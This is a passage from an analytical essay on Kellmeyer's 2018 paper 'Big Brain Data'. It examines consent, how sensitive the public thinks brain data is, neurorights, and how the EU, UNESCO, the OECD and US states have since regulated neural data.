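Companies were a long way from granular consent if 17 of them did not even mention the data in question. The audit is weaker evidence of what companies did, because it covers only their documents. A company that encrypted everything without saying so would not be counted among the six. Genser and colleagues also conclude that 29 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 had policies saying so, and the other nine were unclear. Although the researchers meant to exclude devices that only stimulate the brain, their list includes a headset whose only listed technology is electrical stimulation for depression.

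The silence may be deliberate. An executive told Minielly and colleagues that most companies he or she knew had no data privacy policies and avoided them on purpose, because "there's no winning that debate". This is one person's account, but it suggests that companies will not improve their terms unless someone requires them to.

Better terms would still leave the pressures to agree that Kellmeyer describes. Users often care more about the rewards of a service than the threat to their privacy. Teenagers or people with social anxiety may agree because they fear exclusion, and refusing may make a product worse or unusable. The former Chilean senator Guido Girardi accepted a privacy policy that let the headset company Emotiv keep his recordings and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved, according to The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from*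 (2026). With his free licence, he could not get the recordings himself.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that people cannot meaningfully consent to the collection of some data if a company can use that data to infer other facts that no notice mentioned. This applies strongly to EEG, because software five years from now may be able to infer more from a recording made today.

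### What the public considers sensitive

Kellmeyer thinks clear terms need to be accompanied by more "data literacy", a basic public understanding of what big data and machine learning can and cannot do. He would also include brain data in future educational policy.

Huang, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data*, give a rough measure of public opinion before Kellmeyer's paper. They ran an online survey in the first week of December 2017, about two months before he submitted it. People rated 33 kinds of information from 1 (not at all sensitive) to 4 (very sensitive). The researchers discarded 1,126 of 2,576 responses and analysed the remaining 1,450.

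Social security numbers had the highest mean score, 3.86. Thoughts in one's mind averaged 3.44, the same as credit scores and slightly below phone conversations (3.52). A graph of one's brainwaves averaged 3.17, and information about one's focus 2.95. As a group, the mental items averaged 3.11, between private information such as text messages (3.35) and more public information such as political views (2.62).

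So people rated the recording as less sensitive than the thoughts that someone might one day decode from it. Huang and colleagues suggest that consumers may not know how companies could use such data, which would support Kellmeyer's call for education. But the respondents may have judged correctly that a graph of brainwaves revealed very little to a stranger in 2017. The survey did not test what they knew about the information they rated. Graduates, who made up 43% of the sample but 30% of the population, rated mental information as slightly more sensitive than others did.

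The differences between items still matter for policy, because a law that treats a concentration score exactly like a decoded thought would not match how these respondents saw the two.

### Rules for the source or rules for the use

Kellmeyer points out that biomedical data have no generally accepted definition. Most people would include a blood test or fitness tracker readings, but phone location data and social media posts are less clear. He proposes that democratically legitimate bodies, such as the European Commission, draw up a classification that defines biomedical data precisely and ranks them by risk, including the potential for misuse. He says nobody can settle whether brain data are a special class until such a definition exists.

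Kellmeyer uses suicidality to show how the categories blur. One study he cites predicted suicidal behaviour from electronic health records, and a news report described Facebook software that identified suicidal users from what they wrote. He gives no comparable case for EEG, but he supposes that a headset company could identify suicidal users from its recordings.

A law that regulates data by its source might protect the health record strictly and the posts very little. Protection for the EEG would depend on whether legislators had named it. Yet an employer who rejected an applicant as a suicide risk would do her the same harm whichever source he used. A law that regulates how data is used could forbid him to act on any of the three, while letting a clinic use them to offer help.

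Ranking by risk is harder than either, because it would have to account for how accurate the inference is, who holds the data and what else the data contain. The applicant chose the words of her posts and may have told her doctor about her state of mind, but she could not choose what her EEG contained. The bodies in charge would also need to revise the ranking whenever somebody built a better decoder.

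In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also says that many US state laws define neural data too narrowly, leaving out data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In his essay on inference, Solove cites studies that used Facebook likes to infer drug use with 65% accuracy and political party with 85%. An industry leader interviewed by Minielly and colleagues similarly said they had never seen consumer neurotechnology reveal anything that digital observation of behaviour could not.

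José Muñoz, who supported Girardi's case before Chile's Supreme Court, argues in The Transmitter for regulating brain data according to how they are used. He is concerned about basic researchers, who face legal definitions that differ from state to state. A rule against harmful uses could let a laboratory share recordings for science while restricting a company that wanted to profile its customers.

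The best argument for special protection of brain data is that a rule about use does little until somebody uses the data, and outsiders may never find out. Genser and colleagues warn that companies could later reuse recordings for purposes the consumer never agreed to. According to Sun and colleagues, removing names may not make the recordings anonymous. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) calls for specific rules on neural information, like those for genetic information.

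These arguments justify strict limits on collecting and keeping brain recordings better than they justify treating the brain as unique. Genomes also identify people and reveal more as science advances. A classification could protect any data that people give off involuntarily and that others can keep reinterpreting. It would cover EEG without having to define the nervous system. Lawmakers can also use both approaches. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General has recommended the highest legal protection for neural data and a ban on coercive uses in the justice system.

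### Precaution and the influence of companies

The precautionary principle tells regulators to proceed carefully with a new technology when they are uncertain about its dangers. Kellmeyer thinks Europe has historically relied on it more than the United States, as their long dispute over genetically modified organisms shows. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that refusing a technology also carries risks, so a principle that forbids every risk would forbid every choice. For example, if a regulator delays a brain-controlled speller to protect a paralysed patient's privacy, the delay also leaves her unable to communicate.

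Kellmeyer accepts most of this. He writes that precaution is at best ineffectual when it ignores cost and feasibility, and that it may then block important progress. He still wants to keep precaution as a hedge against unforeseen harms. But he does not explain how a regulator should weigh such harms against known benefits, which leaves his version close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

A better defence would separate harms that regulators can undo from those they cannot. Nobody can recall a leaked archive of brain recordings, but a company can wait a year to start collecting them. This favours caution about storing data from consumer headsets. The case for caution is weaker for medical devices, because a severely ill patient may not have a year to wait.

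Kellmeyer also warns that companies may take over the ethical debate by spending heavily on it. His example is the ethics board of the AI company DeepMind, whose members and mission were not public. He welcomes companies that take part honestly and objects to those that lobby, but his own earlier work shows how close the two kinds of company can be. The 2017 *Nature* comment he co-wrote came from a group that, according to Genser and colleagues, included representatives of major technology companies. Their involvement does not discredit the comment, but it is a reason to require disclosure of funding and affiliations. Kellmeyer only hopes that companies will behave well and asks citizens to challenge them.

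### Four principles without a referee

Kellmeyer ends with four principles that he hopes both enthusiasts and critics of neurotechnology can accept. Researchers should learn as much as possible about how devices affect individuals and society, and involve users in designing them, since most devices so far have been designed from the top down. Drawing on Kant, he argues that companies should treat users as ends and never merely as means to profit, by measurably improving their well-being. Training for engineers, computer scientists and neuroscientists should include ethics and law. Finally, public participation should guide political decisions alongside expert advice.

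Kellmeyer calls this last approach "indirect normativity", which means specifying how people should decide on values rather than which values they should choose. But the demand to treat users as ends is already a value. Taken literally, it is also hard to meet, since few games companies could show that their headsets measurably improve users' well-being. If a fair public process approved the sale of brain data for advertising, the two principles would conflict, and Kellmeyer does not say which should prevail.

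The same problem arises when a patient wants her recordings deleted from an archive that helps doctors detect other people's seizures. Kellmeyer acknowledges that data could be classified to maximise either individual rights or the benefit to society, but he does not choose between these aims.

Kellmeyer names no regulator to inspect the audit trails, no penalty for a company that ignores them and no compensation for people it harms. He also proposes no limit on how much data a company may collect. Genser and colleagues estimate that a typical consumer device may need only about one ten-thousandth of the information it records. If that is even roughly right, a rule against uploading the rest would protect users whether or not they read the terms.

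## How later research and policy have used the paper

Later scholars have cited "Big Brain Data" for its central term and for background claims about pooled data, and Kellmeyer has taken up its themes in his own policy work. Governments and international bodies have written rules that resemble his proposals, but this is poor evidence that anyone read him, because some of his ideas were already in circulation. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect six days after the paper appeared online, and it already required consent to be an active choice. A 2017 comment in *Nature* that he co-wrote had asked that brain data not be shared by default. A later opt-in rule could have come from either of these sources or from somewhere else.

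### What other scholars cite it for

The phrase "big brain data" has spread, but its meaning has changed. Ochang, Eke and Stahl (2023), in *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance*, credit it to Kellmeyer and to a 2017 article by Landhuis called "Big brain, big data". They write about research data that scientists want to share across borders, drawing on a reanalysis of interviews with 21 neuroscientists involved in projects around the world. They stress the volume of the data, citing about 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) for a 20-minute recording of neural activity. They also include recordings from animals and metadata, the descriptive information stored with a recording. Kellmeyer's definition covers only human data and deliberately includes data from consumer devices, which a neuroscientist who uses the phrase today may not have in mind.

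Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, comes much closer to Kellmeyer's concerns. He imagines a woman called Ada who has a stress disorder and wears a device that detects and dampens unwanted emotional responses. It works by comparing her brain activity with examples of normal activity on a cloud server. She then reads in a newspaper that the manufacturer has partnerships with the marketing and security industries. She feels exploited, but giving up the device could make her ill again.

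Kellmeyer's paper is relevant to nearly all of this story, but Rainey cites it only for the point that the cloud service depends on huge amounts of data from many devices. The paper supports that point in general terms. Kellmeyer wrote that machine learning becomes more accurate as data accumulate, and he asked how personal a system's choices could be if it learned from many users in the cloud.

Rainey suggests that companies could list everyone who will receive a user's data, as websites do in cookie notices, though he admits many people would click past the list. He also suggests classifying brain data by use, so that recordings used to treat a diagnosed disorder would count as medical data and get stronger protection. Kellmeyer asked for a classification of biomedical data in 2018, but Rainey does not cite him for this. Rainey's version would protect Ada's recordings while the company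 used them to treat her. It is less clear that the protection would apply to a copy sold to a marketing firm, the use she objects to.

Neither Rainey nor Ochang and colleagues test or dispute Kellmeyer's arguments. Their citations show that the paper is a handy reference, but not that its reasoning persuaded anyone.

### A governance framework with twenty authors

*Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) proposed rules for brain data at several levels of government. *Neuroethics* published the final version in 2022. Kellmeyer is the last of its twenty authors and one of three corresponding authors. It cites his 2018 paper, along with four other works, for the claim that machine learning can draw new inferences by combining data from many sources.

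In their framework, Ienca and colleagues define human brain data as "quantitative data about human brain structure, activity and function", a definition the 2018 paper lacked. Voice recordings and phone use fall outside this definition, though companies can combine them with brain data to infer more about someone's mind. The framework also treats brain data as a special class, while Kellmeyer had left open whether it is one.

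The first of its four groups of proposals is binding regulation. Brain data would join genetic and health data as a "special category" under the GDPR, which companies may process only under listed conditions. Health insurers would need a user's explicit written consent to see signs of illness in data from a consumer headset. Labour law could stop employers from using brain data to monitor productivity or dismiss people.

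In discussing ethics and soft law (standards without legal force), Ienca and colleagues repeat Kellmeyer's call for opt-in consent and make it more specific. A company would have to tell users what it decodes and how accurately, who gets access, and who is liable for a breach. It would also have to check that it could not achieve the same result with a less intrusive method that needs no brain data.

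Under responsible innovation, the framework covers the design and marketing of devices. A headset could transmit only some of its EEG channels, or filter out frequencies that the service does not need. This addresses an important omission in Kellmeyer's 2018 paper, which proposed no limit on how much data a company may collect. The framework also correctly describes the purpose of differential privacy, which the 2018 paper did not.

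Under the last heading, human rights, Ienca and colleagues want protection for mental privacy and mental integrity, but leave open whether this needs new rights or new interpretations of existing ones.

Their best evidence that existing law falls short comes from specific rules in the GDPR and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. The GDPR normally requires a company to state its purpose before it collects personal data, but an EEG sensor cannot pick up only the signals that serve that purpose. Among products with no medical purpose, the Medical Devices Regulation covers those that stimulate the brain but not those that only record its activity. A game headset that sends a current into the brain therefore faces stricter rules than one that only records from it.

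Making brain data a special category would not protect all of it. Ienca and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not apply to anonymised data. They suggest that the new category would protect recordings even when nobody can link them to a person, but the GDPR's special categories cover only personal data. A company that successfully argued its archive was anonymous would be exempt from both the ordinary rules and the stricter ones.

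### The question of neurorights

Neurorights are proposed human rights that specifically protect the brain and mind, such as a right to mental privacy. In 2018 Kellmeyer called the question of whether brain data need such rights important but beyond the scope of his paper. He took up the question in *‘Neurorights’* (Kellmeyer, 2022), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI. By then he was using "mental privacy", the usual term in the debate, instead of *mens mea*, the term he had proposed earlier.

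Kellmeyer describes a dispute between conservatives, who think existing human rights already protect the mind, and reformers, who think neurotechnology gives such unprecedented access to the mind that the law needs new or amended rights. One problem is that each new right gives courts more conflicts between rights to resolve. An inalienable right to mental privacy could, for example, stop the defendant in the 2018 paper from using his own decoded mental states as evidence. Kellmeyer also reports the worry that "rights inflation", turning ethical demands into fundamental rights, makes it harder for a society to deal with structural injustice.

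Kellmeyer concludes that existing rights, such as freedom of thought, are a sufficient foundation but that people need better ways to enforce them. He says governments should connect these rights to specific laws, such as those on consumer protection, and supplement the laws with professional codes and international standards. He presents this as a position between the two camps, but he agrees with the conservatives that the world does not need new rights. He says conservatives must show precisely how existing law would protect the mind in particular contexts, but his chapter does not do this for any device.

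Kellmeyer has a stronger reply to a more basic objection, which a materialist might raise, that the law cannot protect mental states nobody can measure or explain. He replies that courts already deal with hate speech and perjury, which depend partly on what goes on in people's minds, without measuring any of it.

In the chapter, Kellmeyer also asks whether the law should protect the recordings, the information extracted from them, or both, and whether it should consider how people use that information. He briefly suggests "data fiduciaries", trustworthy institutions that would handle any data that could reveal someone's mental life. A fiduciary must act in the interests of the person it represents, so this arrangement would ease his earlier worry about commercial data banks.

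The argument for new rights has since lost some support. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the debate seems to be ending, and the Neurorights Foundation has removed a statement calling for new human rights from its website. Kellmeyer favoured this direction, but he was one of many people arguing for it. Chile amended its constitution to protect people against advances in neurotechnology before scholars had reached agreement.

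### His advice to UNESCO, and what official reports cite

Kellmeyer cites his 2018 paper in a chapter he wrote for UNESCO's *The Risks and Challenges of Neurotechnologies for Human Rights* (2023), which grew out of an expert workshop UNESCO held with two universities in November 2021. He cites it for the concern that devices may eventually decode thoughts and feelings, but notes that most neuroscientists would say this was not yet possible in fine detail. The volume carries a notice that the authors' opinions are not necessarily UNESCO's.

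The chapter describes a risk to people who have never used a brain-recording headset. A company that combined its customers' brain recordings with their phone and social media data might learn which everyday behaviour goes with traits such as a short attention span. It could then use phone data alone to sort other people into these "neurotypes" and target them with advertising. The opt-in consent that Kellmeyer recommended in 2018 would not protect those people, because nobody would ask them for a brain recording.

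Kellmeyer also complains that companies market headsets for "relaxation" or "well-being", presumably to avoid the stricter rules for medical devices. He wants binding consumer law as well as ethical guidelines, and suggests certifying consumer devices. To be certified, a company would need scientific evidence for its claims and a clear explanation of its data and algorithms. It would then undergo regular audits and have to report harm. These proposals are more practical than any in the 2018 paper, where he asked for audit trails but didn't say who would inspect them.

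Official reports seem to make little use of the 2018 paper itself. The 2021 report on neurotechnology by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee does not list Kellmeyer in its bibliography. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, produced *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024) with the Spanish data protection authority. That report cites the governance framework when discussing proportionality and the 2017 *Nature* comment elsewhere, but the 2018 paper does not appear in its first 90 endnotes or its recommended readings.

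These regulators thus drew on work that Kellmeyer wrote with many others, and nobody can tell from a joint paper which ideas were his. Ideas can also influence policy without being cited. Hervé Chneiweiss, a former chair of UNESCO's bioethics committee, co-wrote the governance framework and contributed to the same UNESCO volume as Kellmeyer. The two may well have discussed these questions, but that would not show that Kellmeyer changed any particular rule.

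### Laws that resemble his proposals

No EU regulation explicitly names brain data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom*. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) thinks brain data often already belong to the GDPR's special categories, as biometric or health data. Rainey is less sure, because he thinks a brain recording may not identify anyone without other data. If the EDPS is right, European companies already have binding duties of transparency and data minimisation, which go beyond the security measures Kellmeyer wanted to make compulsory.

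The EDPS is also stricter than Kellmeyer about how brain data may be used. It believes brain fingerprinting should generally be limited to healthcare, and that it would be "alarming" for anyone except a healthcare provider to infer a person's health from brain data. Under this view, a headset company should not search its recordings for signs of illness. Kellmeyer asked in 2018 how to classify data that reveal someone's health, but did not propose to forbid companies from drawing such inferences. The EDPS's position is a regulator's opinion on how to apply the law, and a court could disagree.

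The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains binding rules on use. The EDPS notes that it bans manipulative AI, as well as emotion recognition systems in schools and workplaces. The emotion recognition ban would stop an employer from reading workers' moods through an EEG cap. It would not cover Kellmeyer's example of a headset that adjusts a social media feed, since people would use that at home. The manipulation ban might cover it, but someone would first have to show that the feed was manipulating its user and not just learning her tastes, a distinction Kellmeyer found hard to draw.

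Four US states had passed laws protecting neural data by the time UNESCO adopted global standards in November 2025, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*. Senator Chuck Schumer had also introduced a federal bill, the MIND Act, that September. The state laws bind companies, and by naming neural data they settle a question within those states that Kellmeyer left open.

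Laws on neural data differ from Kellmeyer's proposal to classify all biomedical data by risk. A law about neural data does not by itself protect health records or social media posts, which can also reveal a person's state of mind. Solove argues that many states define neural data too narrowly, so their laws miss even some data from the nervous system.

### International standards and voluntary schemes

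UNESCO's standards emphasise mental privacy and freedom of thought, the same concerns that Kellmeyer raised under the name *mens mea*. The standards do not bind companies, so a headset maker would have no new duty until its government passed a law. In the draft of its *Recommendation on the Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), UNESCO asked member states to take any legislative or other measures required, in keeping with their constitutions.

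The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has addressed brain data through Convention 108, its data protection treaty. In *The Privacy and Data Protection Implication of the use of Neurotechnology*, Bertoni and Ienca (2024) examined brain data under that treaty for a June 2024 meeting of the treaty's committee. The treaty binds the states that have joined it, but the paper gives only its authors' opinions. Ienca was also the first author of the governance framework, so this is another case in which one of Kellmeyer's collaborators advised an official body.

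The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued a recommendation on responsible neurotechnology in 2019 and a paper on brain data in October 2026. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes the paper's study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sort their data into four groups: physiological data, non-physiological data, inferences such as a user's emotions, and ancillary data such as device metadata. Most said they were uncertain how the law classifies brain data.

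This supports Kellmeyer's 2018 complaint that there was no accepted classification of brain data. The OECD's analysts recommend clearer classification and rules based on risk, much as he did. They also recommend specifying who is responsible when data pass from one company to another, which he neglected.

Enforcement may also be a problem. The lawyer Jared Genser, who advises the Neurorights Foundation, told LaCasse that the 16 firms in the study reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen firms are too few to represent the industry, but if the pattern is common, the authorities best placed to restrict the trade in brain data may rarely hear from the companies that collect it. Britain's data protection regulator plans to open a public consultation on guidance for brain data in early 2027.

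The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, wants regulators to look beyond individual data. Its non-binding statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, is about "infrastructures", the combinations of devices, cloud services, AI models and business practices through which companies collect and reuse brain data. The group warns that such systems can infer hidden mental states and shape a person's thinking through continuous feedback. Kellmeyer described his imagined headset in almost the same way eight years earlier. However, his compulsory measures dealt mainly with data security, and encryption does not stop a feedback loop that works as the company intended.

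The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025), written for the industry and its partners, comes closest to Kellmeyer's security proposals. It calls for rigorous hardware, software and data security in connected devices. It also calls for lifelong care for people with neural prostheses, which is not among Kellmeyer's safeguards. He wanted legislators to impose the security requirements, but the charter depends on companies' willingness to follow it.

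The council is also planning a seal for responsible neurotechnology, which looks similar to the certificate Kellmeyer suggested in 2023. According to the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies*, a small group of selected organisations will test the criteria before the formal launch. The seal is meant to signal an ethical commitment beyond what the law requires. Careful companies are the most likely to apply, but Kellmeyer was most worried about companies selling unproven devices, and they could keep doing so without a seal.

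EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), a public guide to protecting brain data, shares Kellmeyer's aim of improving public understanding of data. It states that brain data reflect people's thoughts and feelings only crudely, which helps correct talk of mind reading. But it also states that the protection of brain data and mental privacy now counts as a fundamental human right. That is defensible if it refers to existing rights to privacy and mental integrity, which are both in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But readers could easily think that a separate right to mental privacy already exists everywhere, and so expect more legal protection against a headset company than they may have.
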